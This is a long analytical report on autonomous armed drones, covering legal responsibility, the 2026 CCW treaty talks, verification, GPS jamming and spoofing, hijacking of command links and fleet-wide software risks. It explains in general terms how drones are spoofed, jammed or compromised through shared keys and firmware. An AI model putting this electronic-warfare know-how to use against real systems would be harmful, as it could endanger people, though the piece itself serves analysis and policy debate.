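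Under the rule of precautions, the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Nobody can call off this drone after launch, so unless its software can reliably do so, the crew must take all the precautions before launch, and their checks go out of date quickly. Suppose the crew has watched the square and seen no civilians, and that civilian cars enter at random, about once every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one has entered is 39 per cent after five minutes and 99.8 per cent after an hour.

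The same drone could be lawful if the commander limited it to five minutes and one model of tank, in a part of the front that civilians had left. So existing rules do not ban autonomous weapons as such. They also set no maximum error rate, area or flight time, and supporters of a treaty want to add limits like these.

### Who answers for a wrong attack

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that sufficiently autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame for some war crimes. He imagined a machine that learns from experience and bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned of the risk, and they built it to make choices they could not predict. Its commander did not order the attack and could not control it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed a war can be just only if someone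 can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths, so he concluded that using such a machine would be wrong. He compared it to a child soldier, whom adults cannot fully control but who understands too little to be blamed.

The usual view is that existing law already makes commanders responsible for what AI-directed weapons do. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and did not try to prevent or punish them. Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use. But he thinks that when a weapon selects its own targets, it becomes less clear whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state should be held responsible.

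Command responsibility doesn't strictly apply to drones, because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone has no criminal intent. But commanders can often be held responsible for their own decision to launch a weapon, just as they would be for shelling a town blindly. The commander in the farmland example has ordered an indiscriminate attack, whichever car the software chooses.

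Sparrow's argument is therefore weak when the commander knew the weapon was unreliable, and much stronger when a well-tested weapon does something nobody had reason to expect. It is weak for the petrol station attack in Zaporizhzhia, because people chose the station. The seven V2U drones that reportedly left their route in May 2025 to attack vehicles and civilians may fit his argument better, if their commander did not know they could do that. Once such an incident becomes known, though, later commanders have been warned, so the gap in responsibility is widest for a new weapon and should narrow with each failure an army admits to.

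Even a warned commander may escape a criminal conviction, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and carelessness is often not enough. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which involved no autonomous weapon, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime because it judged the attack unintentional. Part of the responsibility gap that Sparrow describes therefore already exists, and autonomous weapons would probably increase the number of deaths for which no one is held criminally responsible.

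Developers are even less likely to face a court. They do their work years before the attack and thousands of kilometres from it, and American law often shields military contractors from lawsuits if they built what the government specified.

States are responsible for what their armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. In principle, this responsibility covers even Sparrow's machine. In 1996, without admitting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But it took Iran eight years and a case at the International Court of Justice to get the money, and a payment from the treasury does little to deter future commanders.

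### What four governments require

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 relies largely on reviews before a weapon reaches the field rather than on a person's approval of each attack. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, unless an exemption applies. The weapon must be designed to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, to stop or ask for instructions. An approved weapon may need another review if its algorithms or intended targets undergo a major change. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

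These are meaningful safeguards, but the Pentagon wrote them for itself and can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. The update the White House ordered in June seems overdue. Mako wants the Pentagon to specify when commanders may take people out of the loop, especially where jamming is heavy.

Ukraine officially requires human involvement in the decision to attack. Mako describes the rule as a ban on "the use of AI during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine puts on many of its drones, so the rule must apply to choosing the target, not to steering the drone. On that reading, a pilot complies by marking a truck on the screen, while the ten quadcopters in the 2024 test did not meet the requirement.

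Jamming and the shortage of soldiers give Ukraine reasons to relax this rule. It could do so without repealing it, by letting crews approve targets earlier and more broadly. A pilot who can't approve a strike on a truck over a jammed link might approve "trucks on this road" before take-off. In time, that might widen to "vehicles in this district". Each step keeps a person's approval on record, but the last is close to the farmland order. The tests in occupied Crimea that former minister Mykhailo Fedorov has described may already relax the rule to some degree in this way.

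Russia opposes any new rules. In September 2026 its delegate told a preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing case for further bans, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that human control is important but wanted its forms "left up to states to decide". Under that approach, the Russian army could presumably count programming a drone to fly to a petrol station as human control.

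At the same meeting, China's delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW. Chinese diplomats have called for a ban on some autonomous weapons since 2018, but the ban they propose is narrow. In a 2022 working paper, China defined "unacceptable" weapons as those that are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can teach themselves to exceed what people expected of them. A weapon apparently needs all five features to qualify, so the ban would not cover a drone that its crew could recall. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met the definition, so China could sign a treaty on these terms and give up very little.

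### The September text

The CCW's expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a list of elements for a possible instrument, and adopted the final version by consensus on September 4, 2026, before the Review Conference in November. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, called this "a monumental result". The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that the laws of war apply. It also requires human control and judgement to ensure that users comply with the law, and lists ways to reduce risks.

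An earlier draft, the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), provisionally treats a weapon as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. Under that wording, an army that programmed the farmland drone to attack "any vehicle" would not be able to claim that, by doing so, a person had selected the car it hit.

The group reached consensus on a text that several delegations found incomplete. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. Panama's delegate regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control. The American delegate praised the text but said the group had run out of time to finish work on how existing law applies and when armies should review modified weapons. France also listed these reviews as unfinished work.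 Their omission is serious for weapons that can change with every software update.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The 2025 resolution had asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

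The vote is strong evidence that most governments want talks, but weaker evidence that they want binding law, because the resolution did not call for the instrument to be binding. At least 35 of the 163 countries had no say in the CCW's decision, because the convention has only 128 parties.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaigners' own count halfway through the Review Conference. The legal news site Jurist describes the same 98 states more cautiously, as "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. Support for starting talks had grown. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and by August 2026 more than 70 had, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

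Several governments had proposed a mandate before the conference opened on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. A CCW protocol is a treaty that binds the states that accept it. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed allowing two years to produce the draft. He did so as chair of the committee on the subject, so his text was an attempt at compromise as well as a Peruvian proposal.

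| Mandate | Task | Expected result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2024–2026 | "Consider and formulate" | Elements of an instrument | 30 days over three years |
| Seven states' proposal | Negotiate | Draft protocol | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate | Draft protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 |
| Adopted on November 21 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument, legal form undecided | 2027 and 2028 |

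Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia delayed the conference from the start by blocking the agenda, and on the final night refused to accept the word "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference adopted the compromise early on Saturday, November 21.

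The United States wanted voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberately filibustering but said the Americans had been looking for wording that everyone could accept. This difference affected the tone of the talks more than the result, because the United States was still unwilling to commit to a binding treaty.

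European governments were divided. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them. After the conference, however, the same outlet listed France, Germany and Britain among the countries that had resisted a binding law, which is hard to reconcile with the October call. France's position in September may explain this. Its delegate favoured negotiations but offered to work on any mandate that could win consensus, and a government with that position could support a treaty in October, then help to weaken it in November.

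The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the matter at the UN Security Council, in a speech published under a headline warning against weapons that put fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). Switzerland's foreign ministry was more pleased, calling the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

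The Swiss have a point, because the experts now have to produce a whole instrument rather than just a list of elements. But the rules they write "could be legally binding, but could also be optional", according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). All 128 parties must again consent to that choice, so Russia and the United States can still refuse in 2028 anything they conceded in November.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that such talks can take as little as 15 months. But the United States and Russia never joined either treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and India, which prefers more discussion, warned in September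 against moving to another forum.

### Could anyone verify a ban?

Limits on autonomous drones would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and check how many warheads were on a chosen missile. An inspector would learn much less from examining FPV drones, because an army could install the software update that makes them autonomous after the inspector had left.

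Reading the code would help only if the army showed the inspector the version it uses. No army would want to, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises its targets could learn how to fool it. National reviews have a milder version of this problem. Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful, but a drone that gets new software every few weeks might need a new check each time. Mako points out that military institutions developed around equipment that changes little during its service life.

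Wreckage can sometimes show whether a person was controlling a drone, as it did for the Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia, who found no antenna and could read the drone's code. But Russia could easily encrypt the computer next time. An antenna doesn't prove that a person was in control, because a drone can carry one and ignore it. A treaty that required every armed drone to have a working control link would ban the V2U without a modem, but not an FPV drone whose crew had switched to automatic targeting.

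*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would compute a short code, called a hash, from each record and give the hash to an international body. The hash would reveal nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different hash. If someone alleged a violation, the army would have to hand over the original record, and inspectors could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

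This could work for a single disputed strike. It would be much harder in a war on the scale of Ukraine's, where 9,000 drones a day would generate more than three million records a year. Inspectors could check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the records showed attacks without human approval, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But an army that broke the rules would not record its violations honestly. Inspectors would have to find an attack in a war zone that matched no record and prove whose drone it was. This would be even harder with drones that have no data link, since they may leave neither an operator's log nor a video.

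States have agreed to bans they could not verify. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has no inspections, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also lacks inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme in breach of it. Armies had little need of blinding lasers, but both sides in Ukraine already value drones that keep working when jammed. This makes cheating on a ban more tempting, and a state that suspects its enemy of cheating has a reason to keep its own software ready.

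A narrower treaty might survive these problems better than a general ban. It could limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate, or ban those that hunt people. Violations would show in the pattern of attacks, even if nobody could inspect the code. A single strike on a pedestrian would prove little, but hundreds of similar strikes by drones without antennas would be hard to explain away. The UN commission on Ukraine inferred a policy from this kind of pattern along the Dnipro. But it did so only after the attacks had begun, and inspecting the drones before use would have given little warning.

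## Taking over a single drone through its radio link or navigation

An enemy can interfere with a drone by radio, either through the link that carries the pilot's commands or through the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. The Russian and Ukrainian armies do this every day, mostly to make drones crash or miss their targets. In 2026 dozens of Ukrainian drones strayed into Finland and the Baltic states, and Ukraine and Lithuania accused Russia of steering them there on purpose. Russian interference probably threw many of them off course, but nobody has published evidence that Russia chose where they went.

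### Four outcomes that people call hijacking

A takeover, strictly speaking, means that an outsider can direct the weapon. Most of what news reports call hijacking falls well short of that.

| Outcome | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|
| The drone is stopped | Nothing on board; enough noise on the right frequencies will do |
| The drone is diverted | The position the drone calculates for itself |
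| The drone is captured | Where and how gently it comes down |
| The drone attacks its own side | Its path, its target and its warhead, all the way to impact |

An outsider who wants to fly an FPV drone back at its owners has to send commands that the drone accepts, view its video feed, and keep both connections working until impact while the original pilot tries to regain control. The drone may also have too little battery left for the return trip.

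A long-range drone that flies to stored coordinates has no pilot to impersonate. If false satellite signals shift its calculated position ten kilometres to the east, it will come down ten kilometres too far west. Whoever sends the signals can move the point of impact, but cannot aim at a particular building without knowing the coordinates the crew entered. No publicly documented case shows an enemy taking over an armed military drone and using it against the side that launched it.

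A drone can still hurt its own side by accident. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh et al., 2025) describes a 2012 crash in South Korea in which an S-100 reconnaissance drone hit its own control vehicle, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean interference with satellite navigation had caused the crash. Even if it had, North Korea would not have chosen where the drone crashed.

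### What protects the command link

The radio link carries commands to the drone and video and flight data back. In *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, a study of civilian drones, Rout and Kumar (2025) explain that such links typically use a security protocol for confidentiality and authentication.

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. Authentication lets the drone check who sent a command. The pilot's equipment uses a secret key to compute a short code from each command and sends both together. The drone, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. An outsider would have to guess the code, and with a 64-bit code only about one guess in 18 billion billion would be right. Each command also needs a running number so that the drone can reject a repeat. Otherwise an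 outsider could record a genuine order to turn left and send it again later.

The best-known failure of a military drone link involved only the video. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian-backed militants in Iraq had watched unencrypted live video from American Predators, using commercial software that cost about $26. American troops had found recordings on a captured militant's laptop. The Pentagon had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it.

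Officials said there was no evidence that the militants could control the aircraft, so this was eavesdropping and does not belong in the table above. The eavesdropping was still useful to the militants, since anyone who can see a drone's video can tell whether it is filming their house.

Neither encryption nor authentication stops jamming. Shrestha and colleagues point out that a jammer can break the connection between a drone and its controller, and that the attacker may then connect their own controller. This should fail if the drone requires a valid key from every new controller, but the key has to stay secret, and a captured drone may contain one.

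### Why satellite navigation is easy to disturb

A navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error of that length makes a satellite seem 300 metres nearer or farther than it is.

GPS signals are also extremely weak. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and a receiver on the ground picks up roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watt. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres from a drone is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so if it sent the same power towards the drone, its signal would arrive a million times as strong.

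An attacker can use that advantage to jam the receiver, which then cannot calculate a position. Spoofing means sending false signals that the receiver accepts, so that it calculates the wrong position. The civilian GPS signal is unencrypted and its format is public. Shrestha and colleagues explain that a false signal needs only slightly more power than the real one for the receiver to use it instead.

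Software can easily detect jamming and switch to other instruments. An article on gov.pl, the Polish government's website, calls spoofing the "most insidious form of interference" because devices keep operating normally while using false data.

### A test in New Mexico and a capture in Iran

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas showed that they could move a drone by spoofing, or sending it false GPS signals. They tested this at White Sands in New Mexico on a small helicopter drone hovering more than half a kilometre away. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it down towards the desert floor, and a safety pilot had to take over to prevent a crash.

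The university owned the drone, which relied on civilian GPS, and the researchers knew exactly where it was. The test is good evidence that an outsider can move a civilian drone off its position without interfering with its command link. It is much weaker evidence about military aircraft, which may use encrypted signals and carry better motion sensors.

Six months earlier, in December 2011, Iran had claimed a far more difficult takeover. It displayed an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone that appeared almost whole. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's link, which made it switch to autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals that made it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials confirmed the loss but blamed a malfunction.

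Shrestha and colleagues present the Iranian version as fact. Iran certainly captured the drone, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did so by spoofing. The drone's condition suggests a fairly gentle descent, which fits a landing better than an ordinary crash. But Iran displayed it with its underside covered, so the landing may have been rough. Spoofing would also have required the drone to accept false signals, although American military aircraft can use encrypted ones. It might have accepted them if it was built to switch to civilian GPS when jamming blocked the military signals, but outsiders don't know whether it was.

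### Ukrainian drones on NATO territory in 2026

Ukrainian long-range drones fly north past Latvia and Estonia to reach Russia's Baltic oil ports. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, describes the first cluster of incidents. On March 23 a drone crashed near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania, probably after leaving its route to the port of Primorsk, and Lithuanian radar did not detect it. On March 25 one crashed in the Latvian village of Dobročina and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, without disrupting the power supply.

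Three more drones came down in south-eastern Finland in late March and a fourth in April. The Finnish air force mistook the first ones for AN-196 strike drones because a fighter pilot had misidentified one in flight. They were Chaika decoys, which have a similar shape, according to Militarnyi's *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones*. Ukraine apologised, and its foreign ministry said Russian interference was the most likely cause, DW reported.

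The most serious incident, on May 7 at Rēzekne in Latvia, 40 kilometres from the Russian border, damaged four empty oil tanks and injured nobody (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Accounts differ on the number of drones. Höller reports that two hit the depot. *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, reports that one exploded there, another crashed in a field and a third left Latvian airspace. When Latvia's defence ministry issued *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, it had found debris only at the depot and was still searching for the second drone. The defence minister resigned within days and the prime minister soon after.

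On May 19, a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia. It was the first time NATO's Baltic air patrol had fired a missile in defence of the alliance since the Baltic states joined in 2004, according to *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (Reuters, 2026). The next day, an approaching drone sent people in Vilnius into shelters and closed the airport, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026).

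The incursions continued through the summer and autumn. A French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on June 8, according to UNITED24 Media. On August 14 allied jets shot down another, which had come from Belarus. Latvia's armed forces said in *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) that it was Ukrainian and "most likely" under the influence of Russian electronic warfare. On November 11, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during a Ukrainian attack on the port of Ust-Luga. One of the alerts covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people, but no injuries were reported (Sytas and Golubkova (2026), *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

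Estonia has published the fullest count. Defence Minister Martin Herem said that Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, mostly for only minutes, and that six had fallen there, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He included the drone that hit the Auvere chimney, but prosecutors had closed that case in October because too little of the drone was left to establish its origin, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026).

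### Did Russia steer them?

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said investigations had proved that Russia deliberately used electronic warfare to divert the Ukrainian drones that struck Latvia. A ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence to support this. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, also called the diversions deliberate, in a post quoted in Ukrinform's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones toward Baltic states*. Höller described Sybiha's statement as the strongest public confirmation yet of a Russian tactic. But Ukraine has not published the investigations, and it has an obvious interest in blaming Russia when Ukrainian drones damage an ally's property.

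Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its Baltic exclave, from three in early 2025 to 36. He said they reached up to 450 kilometres but did not explain how the range was measured. Russia denies such interference.

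Even if both figures are right, the Kaliningrad antennas probably don't explain the Rēzekne incident. Signals at GPS frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth shields low-flying aircraft from distant transmitters. A signal from a 100-metre mast can reach an airliner at an altitude of ten kilometres from 450 kilometres away, but it can reach a drone at 100 metres from only about 80 kilometres away. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometres from Kaliningrad, and the stray drones generally flew low. Russian transmitters nearer the drones' route are a more likely source of the interference, and BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), which reproduces a BBC Russian Service article, names several systems capable of producing it.

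Marek Kohv, an Estonian security researcher, told the BBC he thought Russia was mainly jamming GPS, not steering the drones, and pointed out that some of them had come down in random places. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, also says that claims of systematic Russian takeovers are probably exaggerated.

The Finnish investigation supports this view. According to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), police and border guards concluded that nobody had aimed the four drones at Finland, and that the weather and strong interference with satellite signals over the eastern Gulf of Finland had affected their navigation. Wind matters much more once a drone loses those signals. If it only holds its compass heading, a 30-kilometre-an-hour crosswind will push it 30 kilometres off course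 in an hour.

The small share of drones that entered Estonia also suggests accidents. Herem noted that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 per cent entered the country. A few could still have been steered there deliberately. Errors in all directions would be strong evidence against steering, but nobody outside Russia has counted the drones that strayed east and fell in Russian forests.

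Ukraine's choice of route may have contributed. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine flew its drones close to the Baltic border on purpose, because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this. Herem also listed as possible causes human and technical mistakes in setting the routes, and had no confirmed explanation for the drone that reached Estonia through Lithuania and Latvia on November 11.

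Rēzekne is the hardest case to explain as chance. If a lost drone came down at a random point in an area 40 kilometres by 40, the chance of it hitting the depot, which covers a tenth of a square kilometre, would be one in 16,000. It might also have hit other depots and factories, so the chance of a notable accident somewhere is higher, but the figure is low enough to look for another explanation.

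Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, suggested that the drone's own software had picked the tanks because they looked like its targets in Russia. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports this but notes that officials had no direct confirmation. If so, interference would have brought the drone to the wrong country, and target recognition would then have guided it to the tanks. This seems more plausible than Russia guiding it there, because Russia would have needed to know the drone's stored coordinates.

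Investigators could answer many of these questions from the drones' flight records. A jammed receiver records no position, while a spoofed one records a position that disagrees more and more with the motion sensors. Neither Ukraine nor the Baltic governments have released such records, and an explosion may destroy them.

Just Security argues that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty if its interference sent the drones across the border, even unintentionally, but that an unintended diversion would not normally count as a use of force against them. Russia's legal position weakens with each incident, because after March it must have known that jamming near the border could send armed drones across it.

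### How well the defences work

An army can use encrypted satellite navigation signals, which an attacker cannot forge without the key. The attacker can still jam these signals because they are weak, and may be able to record genuine ones and rebroadcast them with a delay. Expendable drones often have civilian receivers instead, partly because an army that puts its keys in thousands of drones will lose some of those keys to the enemy. Special antennas help against both jamming and spoofing by reducing reception from the direction of the enemy's transmitter, but they make a cheap drone heavier and more expensive.

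Inertial navigation estimates position from the drone's own motion sensors and uses no radio signal. According to BB.LV, many long-range drones rely mainly on these sensors and only occasionally check satellite signals. If the sensors place the drone near Pskov and GPS suddenly places it near Tver, hundreds of kilometres away, the software rejects the GPS position.

A gradual error is harder to catch. Suppose a drone's sensors can be off by five kilometres after an hour. Its software then has to tolerate a disagreement of that size, so it will accept false signals that stay within the limit. At that rate, shifting a drone by 40 kilometres, the distance from the Russian border to Rēzekne, would take eight hours. With cheap sensors that drift five times as fast, it would take less than two hours. Better sensors therefore protect against spoofing as well as jamming.

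False radio signals don't affect visual navigation, but the camera can match few visual features over Lake Peipus or the Gulf of Finland, which lie close to the routes to Russia's Baltic ports.

Fibre-optic control protects the command link best. An enemy would have to reach the cable to interfere, and the pilot can watch and turn the drone away until the last moment. However, the cable can snag or break, and it runs out after a few tens of kilometres at most, which is too short for a drone flying the roughly 800 kilometres from Ukraine to Ust-Luga.

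### The link that could have called the drone back

Onboard autonomy is the other way to protect a drone from a hijacker. If the drone navigates, finds its target and attacks without a radio link, an enemy has no commands to forge or connection to cut, but its owner can't call it back either. If the drones that crossed into Latvia had no link, Ukraine could not have stopped them even if the Latvian air force had told it exactly where they were.

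An army might keep a small receiver on board that accepts only an authenticated order to abort. An enemy who stole the key could then stop the drone but not redirect it. This link is much safer than one that carries steering commands, but the army still has to decide what the drone should do when it receives no signal.

A drone's designers must decide whether it continues or stops when it receives no orders. If it continues, an enemy can jam the recall order, and the drone will attack even after its owner has learned that the target is a school. If it stops unless it repeatedly receives permission to go on, an enemy can defeat the attack with the same jammer. Better encryption doesn't help, because the drone cannot distinguish a blocked order from one that nobody sent. Nordic Wing accepted the risk of losing an attack to jamming with its Raptor, which destroys itself after a long loss of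 contact. Russia accepted the risk of being unable to recall an attack with the V2U drones it built without modems.

Which risk is worse depends on where the drone is flying. Over a stretch of front that civilians have left, being unable to recall the drone may do little harm, and stopping at every jammer would make it nearly useless. On a flight of several hours along the border of a neutral or allied country, there is far more time for something to go wrong, and operators have a stronger reason to want to recall the drone.

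The army can also write limits into the software, such as forbidding an attack outside a certain area or after a certain time. The area limit works only if the drone's calculated position is right. A lost drone's software cannot distinguish a forest in Russia from one in Latvia, Kairišs said, according to Resilience Media. A stricter rule would let the drone attack only if its camera had recently matched the ground below with pictures of the intended area. That might have spared the tanks at Rēzekne. But snow or fog would also make some drones abort near the right target, which an army will be reluctant to accept after flying them 800 kilometres.

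## Taking over a whole fleet through shared software and suppliers

If an army puts the same key in all its drones, an enemy who steals it from one could gain control of the others. Armies buy small drones by the thousand, run them on the same firmware (the built-in software that operates a device's hardware), update them from the same servers and control them through the same networks. This keeps a large force cheap to run, but it also lets one flaw, theft or business decision affect every machine at once. There is no public case of anyone turning a fleet of armed drones against its owner this way. But in October 2026, without any hacking, a speed limit on an American satellite service disrupted Ukrainian drone missions along the whole front.

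### Ten drones, or all of them

Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, each with its own key, and an enemy has a 0.1 per cent chance of compromising any one of them in a given year. If these chances are independent, the army should expect to lose about ten drones. It might lose six or fifteen, but the chance of losing more than 20 is about one in 600. If instead all the drones share one key, which the enemy has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing, the average loss is still ten, but the army will lose either none of its drones or all 10,000.

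| How the army assigns keys | Average loss | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per drone | 10 | Nearly 100% | Practically zero |
| One per group of 1,000 | 10 | About 1% | Practically zero |
| One for the whole fleet | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Engineers call it correlated failure when one cause makes many machines fail together. Ukraine uses thousands of drones a day, so losing ten would make little difference, but it could lose a battle if all of them failed on the morning of a Russian offensive.

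The example assumes that the shared key is as hard to steal as each separate one. In practice, an enemy will work much harder to steal a key that gives access to 10,000 drones, but the army can also guard one key better than 10,000 separate ones. Separate keys also help less than the table suggests if the drones share another weakness, such as a hidden firmware flaw that may let an enemy in without any keys.

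About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers whom Western governments linked to Russian military intelligence entered the management network of the satellite company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory of tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The affected customers included Ukraine's army and a German operator that lost remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept turning. Access to Viasat's management system let the hackers disable the modems together, but they did not gain control of the equipment connected to them.

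### What attackers have managed so far

American weapons have had some basic security weaknesses. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that testers using "relatively simple tools and techniques" had taken control of weapons and worked largely undetected, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. The Pentagon's own test teams did the hacking and the GAO reviewed their results from 2012 to 2017, although the newspaper credited some of the hacking to GAO staff. A two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

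Several weapons still used the default passwords of their commercial software, which anyone could look up. A default password works on every copy of the software where nobody has changed it. In one case, the developers had fixed only one of the 20 flaws that an earlier test had found.

The testers took over some weapons, which makes this stronger evidence than most warnings about hacking. But they had permission, attacked one system at a time, and didn't have to get past an enemy's guards or jammers. The GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell how many were drones or whether one intrusion would have given access to others of the same type.

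In 2021 the GAO reported that the Pentagon was doing more cybersecurity testing and starting it earlier, but that three of the five weapon programmes it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer has little reason to pay for protection that the contract doesn't require. The Pentagon's testing office is now much smaller, so it may find fewer security flaws before an enemy does.

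The clearest case of an attack on a drone force's software supply came in 2025, when somebody broke into the servers of Russian Hackers for the Front, a Russian volunteer group that makes modified firmware for DJI drones. Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that this firmware, called 1001, removes the manufacturer's no-fly zones and height limits, stops the drone from broadcasting its identity and lets it fly without GPS. The group does not publish the firmware because it fears that Ukrainians will get it. Instead, technicians at more than 400 service centres install it from special laptops, which apparently receive new versions from the group's servers.

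The intruders put a false message on the laptops and switched off the servers. The group then told the centres to stop using the laptops, which by its own figures halted work on 500 to 560 drones a day. It checked the firmware from the week before the attack and reported no changes. The intruders could therefore interrupt the supply of modified drones, but they apparently didn't plant a backdoor, a hidden way to control the drones later. However, the group did this check itself and has an interest in reassuring its users.

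Even a tampered version would have spread slowly. At 560 drones a day, it would have reached about 3,900 in a week, compared with the 250,000 drones the group claimed to have modified by then. Drones already at the front would have been safe until somebody brought them back for an update. A manufacturer that updates its machines over the internet could send tampered code to all of them overnight, though it could also send a repair that quickly, which the volunteers can't.

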